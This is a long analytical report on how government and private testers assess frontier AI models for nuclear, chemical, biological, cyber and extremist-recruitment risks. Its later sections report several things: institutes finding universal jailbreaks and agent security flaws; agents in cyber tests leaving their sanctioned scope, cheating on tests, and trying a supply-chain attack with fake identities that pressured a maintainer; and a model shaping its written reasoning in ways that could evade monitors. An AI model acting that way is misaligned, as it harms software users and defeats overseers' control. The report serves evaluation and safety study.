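The sceptic's better argument is that knowing how a bomb works does not provide the plutonium or enriched uranium to make one. Producing either takes an industry that is expensive and hard to hide, and stealing it means getting past guards, barriers and alarms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, held workshops in 2025 with nuclear security experts and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Its *Research Update*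 (2026) concludes that an attacker's main obstacle is access to high-quality nuclear material, not a lack of dangerous knowledge. It adds that strengthening and stress-testing the security of nuclear sites may therefore deserve more attention than the abilities of AI models.

This conclusion suits the AI companies because it leaves the problem largely to others, but that does not make it wrong. The experts at the workshops most feared the theft of material usable in a bomb and the sabotage of a nuclear site, and both would require overcoming formidable physical barriers.

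One answer to the argument about material is that AI could help people get it. The Frontier Model Forum lists three abilities that could, in theory, weaken a nuclear site's defences: piecing together public information about its weak points, planning an attack, and deceiving its staff. If these are the real danger, specialists should test for them. But the NNSA's indicators concern weapons development, and a classifier trained to detect talk of bomb-making might well let through a convincing fake email to a guard, because it looks much like any other fake email.

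The workshops focused on the security of sites partly to avoid the classified information that weapons design involves. But the experts warned that the weaknesses of particular sites, and the threats their guards prepare for, are often sensitive or classified too. Without that information, they said, AI developers would struggle to write realistic tests or set sensible thresholds.

The other answer is to consider a different attacker, a government that wants its own weapon. The workshops dealt only with the security of civilian material and sites. A state with reactors, engineers and money may already have material, or a way to make it, and be held up by a few difficult steps in design or manufacture. A model that shortened those steps could matter. But such a state also employs physicists, who may need a chatbot less than other users do. How much time it would save them depends on what they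 do not yet know, which is for an intelligence agency to assess.

The sceptic also objects that the evidence is not public. When the pilot was made public, Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, though it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the announcement whether the NNSA's testers saw something alarming, or saw very little and helped to build the classifier as a precaution. Anthropic also had something to gain from announcing the work. AI companies were competing for government contracts, and when Anthropic announced a wider research partnership with the Energy Department, it listed the nuclear classifier among their past joint projects.

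Supporters can fairly say that the NNSA had no obvious reason to flatter a start-up, and that publishing the findings would defeat their purpose. The secrecy is therefore reasonable, but it leaves sceptics with nothing to examine.

The two sides agree on more than it seems. A chatbot probably does little for an amateur, who has no nuclear material and no prospect of getting any. It might help a state or a well-funded group that has already solved most of the problem, but only cleared specialists can test whether it does. Even without that answer, a classifier that might stop a nuclear explosion is worth having because the explosion would be so terrible. This is true even if the classifier is very unlikely to be needed, provided that it costs little and does not get in the way of students and engineers. How often it gets in their way depends on its false-alarm rate, which Anthropic could measure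 and publish without revealing any secrets.

### One company's classifier

Anthropic promised to share its approach with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint for any developer willing to work with the NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. There is little public sign that they have, though some may be using something similar without announcing it. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes plans for shared threat models, tests and protections, and says that experts will review anything on the subject before publication. Its January 2026 update mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard but names no member that has adopted Anthropic's. Its plans for future work include tests that need no classified information, which would be easier to share but could not replace the NNSA's.

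OpenAI also works with the weapons laboratories, but for a different purpose. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports a plan to give about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to its models. Some of their work concerns reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, and OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to review those uses and advise on safety. This arrangement does not give OpenAI a tested filter for what the public asks ChatGPT.

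Anthropic's later products screen for nuclear content. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters*, Anthropic's help page for customers whose messages the system has blocked, says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that they sometimes flag ordinary messages. It does not say whether the nuclear screening is based on the NNSA's indicators. A false alarm also has worse consequences here than in the 2025 trial, when a second tool could correct the mistake, because the customer gets an error message.

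The partnership ran into trouble in 2026 for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. On 27 February, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the armed forces use Claude without restrictions (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). A week later, Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The statement did not specify whether red teaming counted as a use.

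Without the NNSA, Anthropic could keep running the classifier but would find it much harder to update. New models may be able to give kinds of help that the original testers never saw, and the company would have no cleared specialists to tell it which kinds matter.

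## What do government specialists add on chemical and biological weapons?

Unlike the design of nuclear weapons, much of the science behind chemical and biological weapons is published, because it is also used to make medicines, vaccines and pesticides. An AI company can hire people who know it, so government specialists have less to add here than the NNSA did in its work with Anthropic.

Government specialists still know some things that a company's biologists don't. Britain and the United States both ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and their records show which steps held up well-funded, trained staff. Intelligence agencies and police also know something about what groups have attempted since, and where they failed. Some of this is public. For example, researchers have written in some detail about why the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed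 in the 1990s, even though it had money and scientists. But a plot that the police stopped early may never become public.

Governments also have laboratories licensed to handle dangerous agents. Their scientists can check whether skill with a harmless substitute carries over to a real agent, which no government would let a novice practise on. How much any of this helps depends on whether testers are asking a model questions, having people write plans with it, or watching novices use it in a laboratory.

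### Written questions

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models with human experts on two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. The experts scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models first beat the experts in biology in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best exceeded them by up to 60 per cent.

That 60 per cent is relative to the experts' score of 38 per cent, so a model that beats them by that margin scores about 61 per cent. On questions about why experiments go wrong, experts scored 44 per cent and the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher in relative terms, or a little over 80 per cent. In mid-2025, models also began to outscore experts on questions that included photographs of laboratory problems.

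UK AISI counted as experts people with doctorates "or equivalent professionals", such as someone with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know little about why an experiment has failed. Even a working scientist usually knows only one narrow field well, but these questions cover many fields, which suits a model trained on large amounts of text about many subjects.

High scores show that a model has the knowledge, but not that a novice would ask the right question or could carry out the answer. UK AISI agrees that a model needs far more than knowledge to match the help a PhD researcher gives in the laboratory. Secret information adds little to the questions, but it can help testers decide which ones matter. If old records show that trained staff repeatedly failed at one step, ten questions about that step are more useful than 200 on general biology.

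### Plans that specialists grade

In its planning tests, UK AISI had models write complete step-by-step laboratory instructions for procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. Other language models graded the instructions on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that something essential is missing. Models first produced workable instructions in late 2024. The institute checked some of the instructions in a real laboratory to validate the scores.

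UK AISI also compared non-experts who used frontier models with a group that had only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for a virology procedure. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the models clearly helped. But UK AISI did not report the underlying success rates, so readers cannot tell whether the models turned a rare success into a common one. Because odds are not the same as chances, the same ratio could mean a rise from one in ten people succeeding to about one in three, or from half to about 82 per cent.

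*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by researchers from Amazon and a private company called Nemesys Insights. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The researchers asked 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science for complete attack plans, and gave them an imagined attacker's life story and a limited budget. Some people planned with an unreleased model and some with a search engine. Others used the search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second.

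Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. At least two scientists and two experts on terrorism or crime read each plan. Some of the terrorism and crime experts had long experience in military, intelligence or police work.

The specialists rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 69 per cent of the chemical cases and 19 per cent of the biological ones. But the model did not improve people's plans enough in either field to meet the study's definition of "material uplift". The quality of a model's instructions is therefore a poor predictor of uplift, perhaps because people can find much of the same material with a search engine. The model did meet the definition for radiological weapons, but no longer did when Amazon retested it after retraining it and updating its filters.

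To count, an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an old plan. In the chemical cases, the model helped people improve the non-scientific parts of plans they already had, but this did not meet all three criteria.

Nobody carried out the plans, so every estimate of success was a specialist's opinion. Gupta and colleagues decided which estimates were worrying by comparing them with how often known attempts had led to real attacks. A government could have improved this comparison, because officials have probably kept some attempts secret from private researchers.

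Small planning tests show much less. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether Beam, the company's new model, gave novices more help in planning a biological weapon than a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help, but acknowledged that the group was small and the results included a significant outlier. Finding no clear difference in such a small trial does not rule one out, and comparing two models does not show how much either helps beyond what a search engine provides.

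### Novices in the laboratory

Only a supervised laboratory study can show whether people can do the physical work. UK AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It did not publish success rates or results from novices who worked without a model. Persistent people may both ask the model more questions and do better work, in which case the model helped less than the correlation suggests. Transformer's headline, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, is stronger than the published evidence supports.

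*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with more cautious findings. The trial was run because it was unclear whether a novice could turn a model's high test scores into laboratory work, as one of the researchers explained in a piece for METR (2026). It gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves a set of tasks. Three core tasks used harmless materials to stand in for making a virus.

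The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

| Share completing all three core tasks | With models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
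| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

Almost everyone in the trial failed, with or without a model. This is reassuring about novices, but it also made the trial a weak test of the models. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

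In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and values below 1, which would mean that models lower the success rate. It also makes a tripling of the success rate unlikely for these people and these models.

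Some of the detailed results suggest that the models helped a little. When the task was to keep cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

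But the group with model access became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because watching someone's hands teaches things that text does not. Unlike UK AISI, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between using a model more and succeeding at the cell task.

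Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The Forum's member companies stood to gain from a reassuring result, and the Forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and the team registered its main measure of success before the trial began.

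The trial's result may not hold for 2026 models. The participants used models from the summer of 2025, after four hours of training, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture to one. Models have since improved, and many people have had more practice with them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also describes AI systems that can plan and run physical experiments themselves, which might replace some of the manual skill the novices lacked. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But they also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

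Even a large uplift would not lead to an equally large increase in attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A better estimate would require knowing how many people want to cause an outbreak and lack only the skill. Forecasters have to guess this number, but an intelligence agency may have some evidence.

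### What reaches the release decision

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic treats it as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, but not new ones. The company judged that Opus 5 poses no more of this risk than an earlier model, Mythos 5, and therefore gave it the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8. The card's summary presents these conclusions as Anthropic's own. It mentions UK AISI in the passage on cyber tests, but not in the one on chemical and biological risks.

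OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, Astra's chemical and biological risk remains at "High", below the level at which a model could create a new threat entirely by itself. The UK AISI findings the site quotes also concern cyber attacks.

On this evidence, the companies appear to have reached the chemical and biological verdicts on both models themselves, though government testers may have had more influence than the public can see. UK AISI says it assesses models' abilities against the companies' risk thresholds, so a company may have a second assessment that it does not publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share many details of their tests with national institutes. The public gets less detail, and Gupta and colleagues cite research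 in which no developer's report met all the criteria of STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests.

Anthropic's verdict also changes which tests are useful. The company already assumes that Opus 5 can help with known weapons, so another trial with novices would probably not alter its protections much. It is harder to determine whether a model could help skilled people make a new weapon. Records of old weapons programmes are of limited use here, because those programmes never made that weapon. Intelligence about which skilled teams exist and what they are working on may be more useful.

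Little is public about CAISI's own chemical and biological results. CSET advised CAISI to continue using classified datasets, which implies that it already has some. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. A joint assessment of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 dealt with cyber abilities.

UK AISI's latest biological work concerns specialised scientific models, which do narrower jobs than a chatbot. In October 2026, it reported that removing selected data from the training of open-weight protein models, which anyone can download, is an effective safeguard, but that further training may undo it. It also tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, developers gain less by restricting access to such tools.

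### Could private groups do the same work?

Private groups ran both the Amazon study and the Active Site trial, so a sceptic might ask why governments should be involved. Private researchers have also been more open. Hong and colleagues published their methods, results for each group and analysis code, while UK AISI described its laboratory studies with novices in two sentences.

Private groups can do most of the testing work themselves. They can write questions, recruit novices, keep graders from knowing who used a model, and run laboratory trials with harmless materials. They can hire former intelligence officers, as Nemesys Insights and Amazon did. They also know how to handle sensitive results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, for example, describes a test dataset whose release was on hold pending a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous.

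However, a private group could not check its grading rubric against weapons records that are still classified, or compare a model's advice with the mistakes of people the police are secretly watching. It would also struggle to confirm that a harmless task is a fair substitute for work with a dangerous agent. Some universities and companies are licensed to handle dangerous germs, but few private laboratories can work with chemical warfare agents.

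These are small parts of a test, but an error in any of them would affect everything that follows. If the rubric gives too much weight to a step that real attackers find easy, even a trial with 500 novices and dozens of blinded graders will measure the wrong thing precisely. Government specialists could prevent this without running the trial themselves, by choosing the steps to test and checking the rubric before private researchers recruit anyone.

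How often government specialists would find a mistake is unknown. UK AISI attributes none of the chemical and biological results in its trends report to secret information. The case for using them therefore depends more on what agencies are likely to know than on published tests in which that knowledge made a difference.

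## What has government testing found on cyber attacks and safeguards?

The case that officials know more than AI companies is weakest for cyber attacks, out of all the dangers governments test for. The companies employ strong security researchers, no law stops them from learning how hackers break into computers, and they can practise without a licensed laboratory.

The tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much private testers can learn. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a newer version of the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security firm Irregular, reports that Astra succeeded in all of the firm's simulated network attacks, while an earlier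 OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had succeeded in 94 per cent. Astra scored 52 per cent on evading detection, barely more than Sol.

Governments still have some knowledge that these testers lack. Intelligence agencies watch foreign hackers, so they may know which steps slow them down. Official security centres help protect power grids and ministries, and they see how those networks are laid out and guarded. They also hear about flaws that attackers are already exploiting, sometimes before the software's maker does. The US government publishes a catalogue of exploited flaws, but an agency may hold back a flaw it has only just discovered in use.

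This knowledge would help settle a question the private tests left open. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, meaning those with the strongest defences. Both may be right, because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. A minister would want to know which description fits the country's power stations, and an AI company can't tell them.

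### A 32-step break-in

UK AISI's best-known cyber test uses a range, a practice network that testers build for attackers to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes this range, "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network. An AI agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

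The range tests whether a model can combine many skills across several machines, as a real attacker must, whereas each capture-the-flag exercise tests one skill in isolation. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved 73 per cent of UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

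Small gains in reliability matter a great deal over 32 steps. Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of getting through each step, whatever happened before. Its chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself 32 times:

*p*^32 = 0.30 gives *p* ≈ 0.963, and *p*^32 = 0.60 gives *p* ≈ 0.984.

So a model whose success rate per step rises from about 96 to 98 per cent doubles its chance of taking over the network. This is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often try again.

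Ten attempts are also very few. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and finished nine in total, the split would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37 per cent of the time. The results on UK AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence that the newer version had improved. It finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it. Cooling Tower involves the computers that control industrial machinery, although the earlier version got stuck in the part with ordinary office systems.

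Both ranges have little security software and no defenders watching the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Defenders could greatly reduce a model's success rate. Suppose a model finishes 60 per cent of its attempts on an undefended network. If defenders had a 1 per cent chance of catching it at each step, it would finish about 43 per cent of the time, and if they had a 5 per cent chance, about 12 per cent. The people who defend a ministry's network may know which of these invented detection rates is closer to the truth, and this is probably the most useful thing they could tell a tester. UK AISI said that it would build ranges with active defences, but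 it does not mention relying on any secret information for its published results on The Last Ones.

In other ways, the tests understate what the models can do. UK AISI limited each attempt on the ranges to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the models were still improving when they reached the limit. The institute also runs a set of shorter cyber tasks and estimates how long a task models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the upper limit of its ability.

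Even without secret information, a government can help by testing rival companies' models on the same cyber range. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' objections, including that GPT-5.5 was equally good on various cyber tests. UK AISI's results partly support the sceptics, since GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. Anthropic could not easily have made this comparison itself, because a company rarely gets to test a rival's model with the safeguards off. A private evaluator that both companies trusted could make the comparison just as well as a government.

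UK AISI also compares these models with open-weight ones, which people can run without a company monitoring their use. In July 2026, it found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a closed model's safeguards mainly give defenders time to prepare before open-weight models reach the same capabilities.

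### Breaking the safeguards by invitation

In 2025, at the invitation of OpenAI and Anthropic, CAISI and UK AISI spent months looking for weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. During this work, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Under some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to control the computers the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but its team then combined knowledge of ordinary hacking and AI systems to produce an attack that worked about half the time.

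| | CAISI with OpenAI | UK AISI with OpenAI | Both institutes with Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What they tested | Security of ChatGPT Agent | Safeguards against biological misuse | Classifiers that detect jailbreaks |
| Access | Early access, then the released product | Unreleased safeguards, internal rules and the monitor's written reasoning | Early classifiers, their live scores, and models with anything from no protection to full protection |
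| Problems found | Two flaws | More than a dozen reports | Five kinds of finding, no total given |
| Time to fix | One business day | Not given | Not given |
| What changed | OpenAI fixed both flaws | Product settings, enforcement of rules and classifier training | Individual patches, better detection and a restructured safeguard system |

The repair time of one business day applies only to the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Other repairs were larger. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that one universal jailbreak, which works for many different harmful requests, led it to restructure its safeguards. A patch would have stopped that jailbreak but left the underlying weakness in place.

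OpenAI met UK AISI roughly once a week from May to August 2025. After each round of attacks, it strengthened its safeguards and let the institute try again. Anthropic kept in daily contact with the institutes during critical phases. It also gave them its list of known weaknesses so they could focus on finding new ones.

OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the company's safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. This is encouraging, but the account comes from the company being tested. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI published a detailed account of its own. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI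 Innovation* (2025) both refer readers to the companies' posts for details.

### Had the companies missed the problems, or not looked?

OpenAI ran three other testing campaigns on its biological safeguards, totaling more than 5,000 hours, and UK AISI still produced more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. But UK AISI had inside access that a real attacker would lack, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

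The flaws in ChatGPT Agent are harder to interpret because accounts of them conflict. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws were useless, which would mean they had seen the flaws and dismissed them. In its post, OpenAI attributes this mistake to CAISI and calls the flaws "novel", so the company had probably not found them. An attack that crosses from ordinary software into AI is easy to overlook if one team examines the software and another examines the model.

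Anthropic invited the institutes to test prototype safeguards, some before it had released the models they would protect. Finding a weakness in a prototype doesn't show that Anthropic's staff would have missed it, because they may not have finished their own search. Anthropic also pays members of the public who report weaknesses. It says they send in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle problems that require deep technical knowledge.

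A company could estimate how many weaknesses it has missed by comparing its list with the government's. Suppose a company finds 40 weaknesses and government testers, working separately, find 15, of which 10 are on the company's list. The company has then found two-thirds of what the government found. If it has also found two-thirds of all the weaknesses, there are 60 in total. The two lists together contain 45, so 15 would remain undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because a weakness that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other too.

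This comparison only works if the government testers don't see the company's list first. Anthropic shared its list to save time. That was sensible for finding new weaknesses but made it harder to judge how thorough Anthropic's own staff had been. Neither company published figures on the overlap.

### Which institute gets the credit?

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable, two of its most capable models, each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. Transformer took this as a sign that UK AISI was better at the work, and noted that it had more than three times CAISI's staff.

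The difference in resources makes this plausible, but system cards are a poor measure of who found what, because developers write them and decide which findings to include. Anthropic's 2025 post credits many of its findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which institute they came from, and NIST says that CAISI did that year's work in partnership with UK AISI. Counting the credits for ChatGPT Agent's security flaws would have favoured CAISI.

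CAISI's work also had fewer chances to become public in 2026. Transformer reports that the Trump administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos and Fable only days before they went offline, which may have been too late for any findings to appear in the card. It could also have given a developer findings that the developer was not allowed to publish. So UK AISI's work is more visible in the cards, which is some reason to think that it found more, but the cards can't show how much CAISI found.

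### When a test reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that testing dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. It was comparing an old cyber range with a new one and had run seven models a total of 122 times. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and let the agents use the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

UK AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions outside the range in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, and the code might have reached other people's software from there. The agent created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence that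 any of the actions caused real harm.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs with it, or about 21 per cent. Sol's two actions both happened in one of its 35 runs, or about 3 per cent. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates probably exaggerate how often an agent would do this by itself, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol reused a login token that another lab's agent had left where anyone could read it.

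Open internet access and missing classifiers made the behaviour possible, but the institute identified other causes. It had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a set-up mistake made the task seem impossible to solve by the intended route. Other agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

UK AISI had a warning before the first unsanctioned action. Four days earlier, on 21 July, it published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which found that every model analysed had sometimes broken the rules of its cyber tests. During one test that was impossible by mistake, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt failed, but the model had an unsolvable task and an internet connection, as did some of the agents later that month. UK AISI admits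 that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but UK AISI did not receive its first alert until 28 July. It then stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents during the test. UK AISI did at least catch the problem itself, and it published what had happened a week later.

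Private testers had similar accidents, so moving this work to them would not remove the hazard. Irregular told OpenAI in July that a test meant to be offline had been connected to the internet by mistake, and that a model had broken into a real website with the same name as an invented target. Anthropic found four incidents, also caused by a mistaken internet connection, in tests built by a single outside partner. The models in the private tests had been told that they were offline, whereas UK AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose.

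After the incident, UK AISI changed its rules so that staff must justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It began building controls that limit where agents can go online, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It added checks that each task can be solved as intended, and began auditing old tests for behaviour it might have missed. It also said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes such incidents as forcing top researchers to rethink their security. In October, UK AISI published an update on its new protections and the remaining work.

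These changes may make the test understate the danger, because an agent that can't download the tools it wants may perform worse than a criminal's agent would. But nobody should give an agent with an open internet connection the information that makes government testing most valuable, such as how a power company defends its network. As the institute's controls improve, it can safely use more of this information.

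### The same behaviour in simulation

UK AISI used simulations to study the problem more safely. On 28 September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on, as Mythos 5 tried to do in July. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests in which Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission but then continued without a human's approval.

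OpenAI had presented Astra as better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent results out of its launch announcement, although OpenAI had included such results in the system card. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming, but the announcement alone did give readers incomplete information.

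Both sets of results can be accurate. OpenAI had looked for misbehaviour, but most of a company's coding tasks give a model no reason to attack anyone, while UK AISI was looking specifically for supply-chain attacks. A model can behave better in ordinary work and worse in the rare situations that matter most for security. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the card that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

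UK AISI also examined whether people could monitor Astra. Many monitoring systems read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. When told to control what it wrote in its reasoning, Astra complied in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. The institute concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but it had little time and did not test whether Astra would succeed.

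The institute planned to monitor cyber tests partly by reading summaries of the model's reasoning, but up to 80 per cent of them were missing when Astra worked on long simulated attacks. OpenAI would have to supply the summaries more reliably for this part of the new monitoring to work.

As of 25 November, UK AISI's blog listed no newer cyber results. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give the institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. UK AISI can still look for weaknesses in the model, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

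## What do language and regional expertise add?

Extremist recruitment messages depend on the reader's language and local grievances, unlike attack code, which works the same way in Nairobi as in London. Influence operations, in which a government or group secretly tries to change what people in another country believe, also depend on language and local grievances.

A model's safeguards may be weaker in some languages than in others, which is a problem when testers build tasks and try to draw out the model's ability (elicitation). If they ask everything in English, they may see refusals that someone asking in Telugu would not get, and wrongly conclude that the safeguards hold.

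Graders, whether people or language models, may also misread answers in a language they don't know well, which makes the grades unreliable even if the questions are good.

Some threats are visible only to people who know a region's armed groups, slang and old conflicts, or which pumping station a town depends on. Without such people, testers write the wrong threat model and base every later step on it. Fluency alone doesn't prevent this, because a professor of Arabic in Cairo may never have heard a code word that a group in Yemen adopted last month.

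### One question on its way through a test

Suppose a violent group called the Lantern Brotherhood recruits young farm workers in an invented country. Testers write the request "Write a message persuading a lonely young man to join an extremist group" in English and put it through a translation program.

The translation is accurate, but only newsreaders and prosecutors use its word for "extremist". A recruiter would not use it to describe his own group.

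The model refuses when a request contains the official word. Nobody on the team speaks the local dialect, so the testers record a refusal and move on. A real recruiter would try again in the mix of dialect and English that young people type. They would ask for a friendly invitation to "help with the harvest", the Brotherhood's phrase for joining, and the model would probably write it.

Even if the testers obtained that invitation, the grading model would mark it harmless, because it reads as a warm note about farm work and nothing in the rubric would flag it.

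A regional specialist would rewrite the question in a recruiter's words and supply the follow-up requests. The specialist would also add to the rubric that a harvest invitation is worrying if it arrives in January and asks the man not to tell his brother. Most people who mention the harvest are farmers, so a grader who flagged them all would be useless. The specialist might even advise against running the test. If the Brotherhood recruits only through cousins, face to face, a well-written message gives it little uplift.

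### Ten languages, two models

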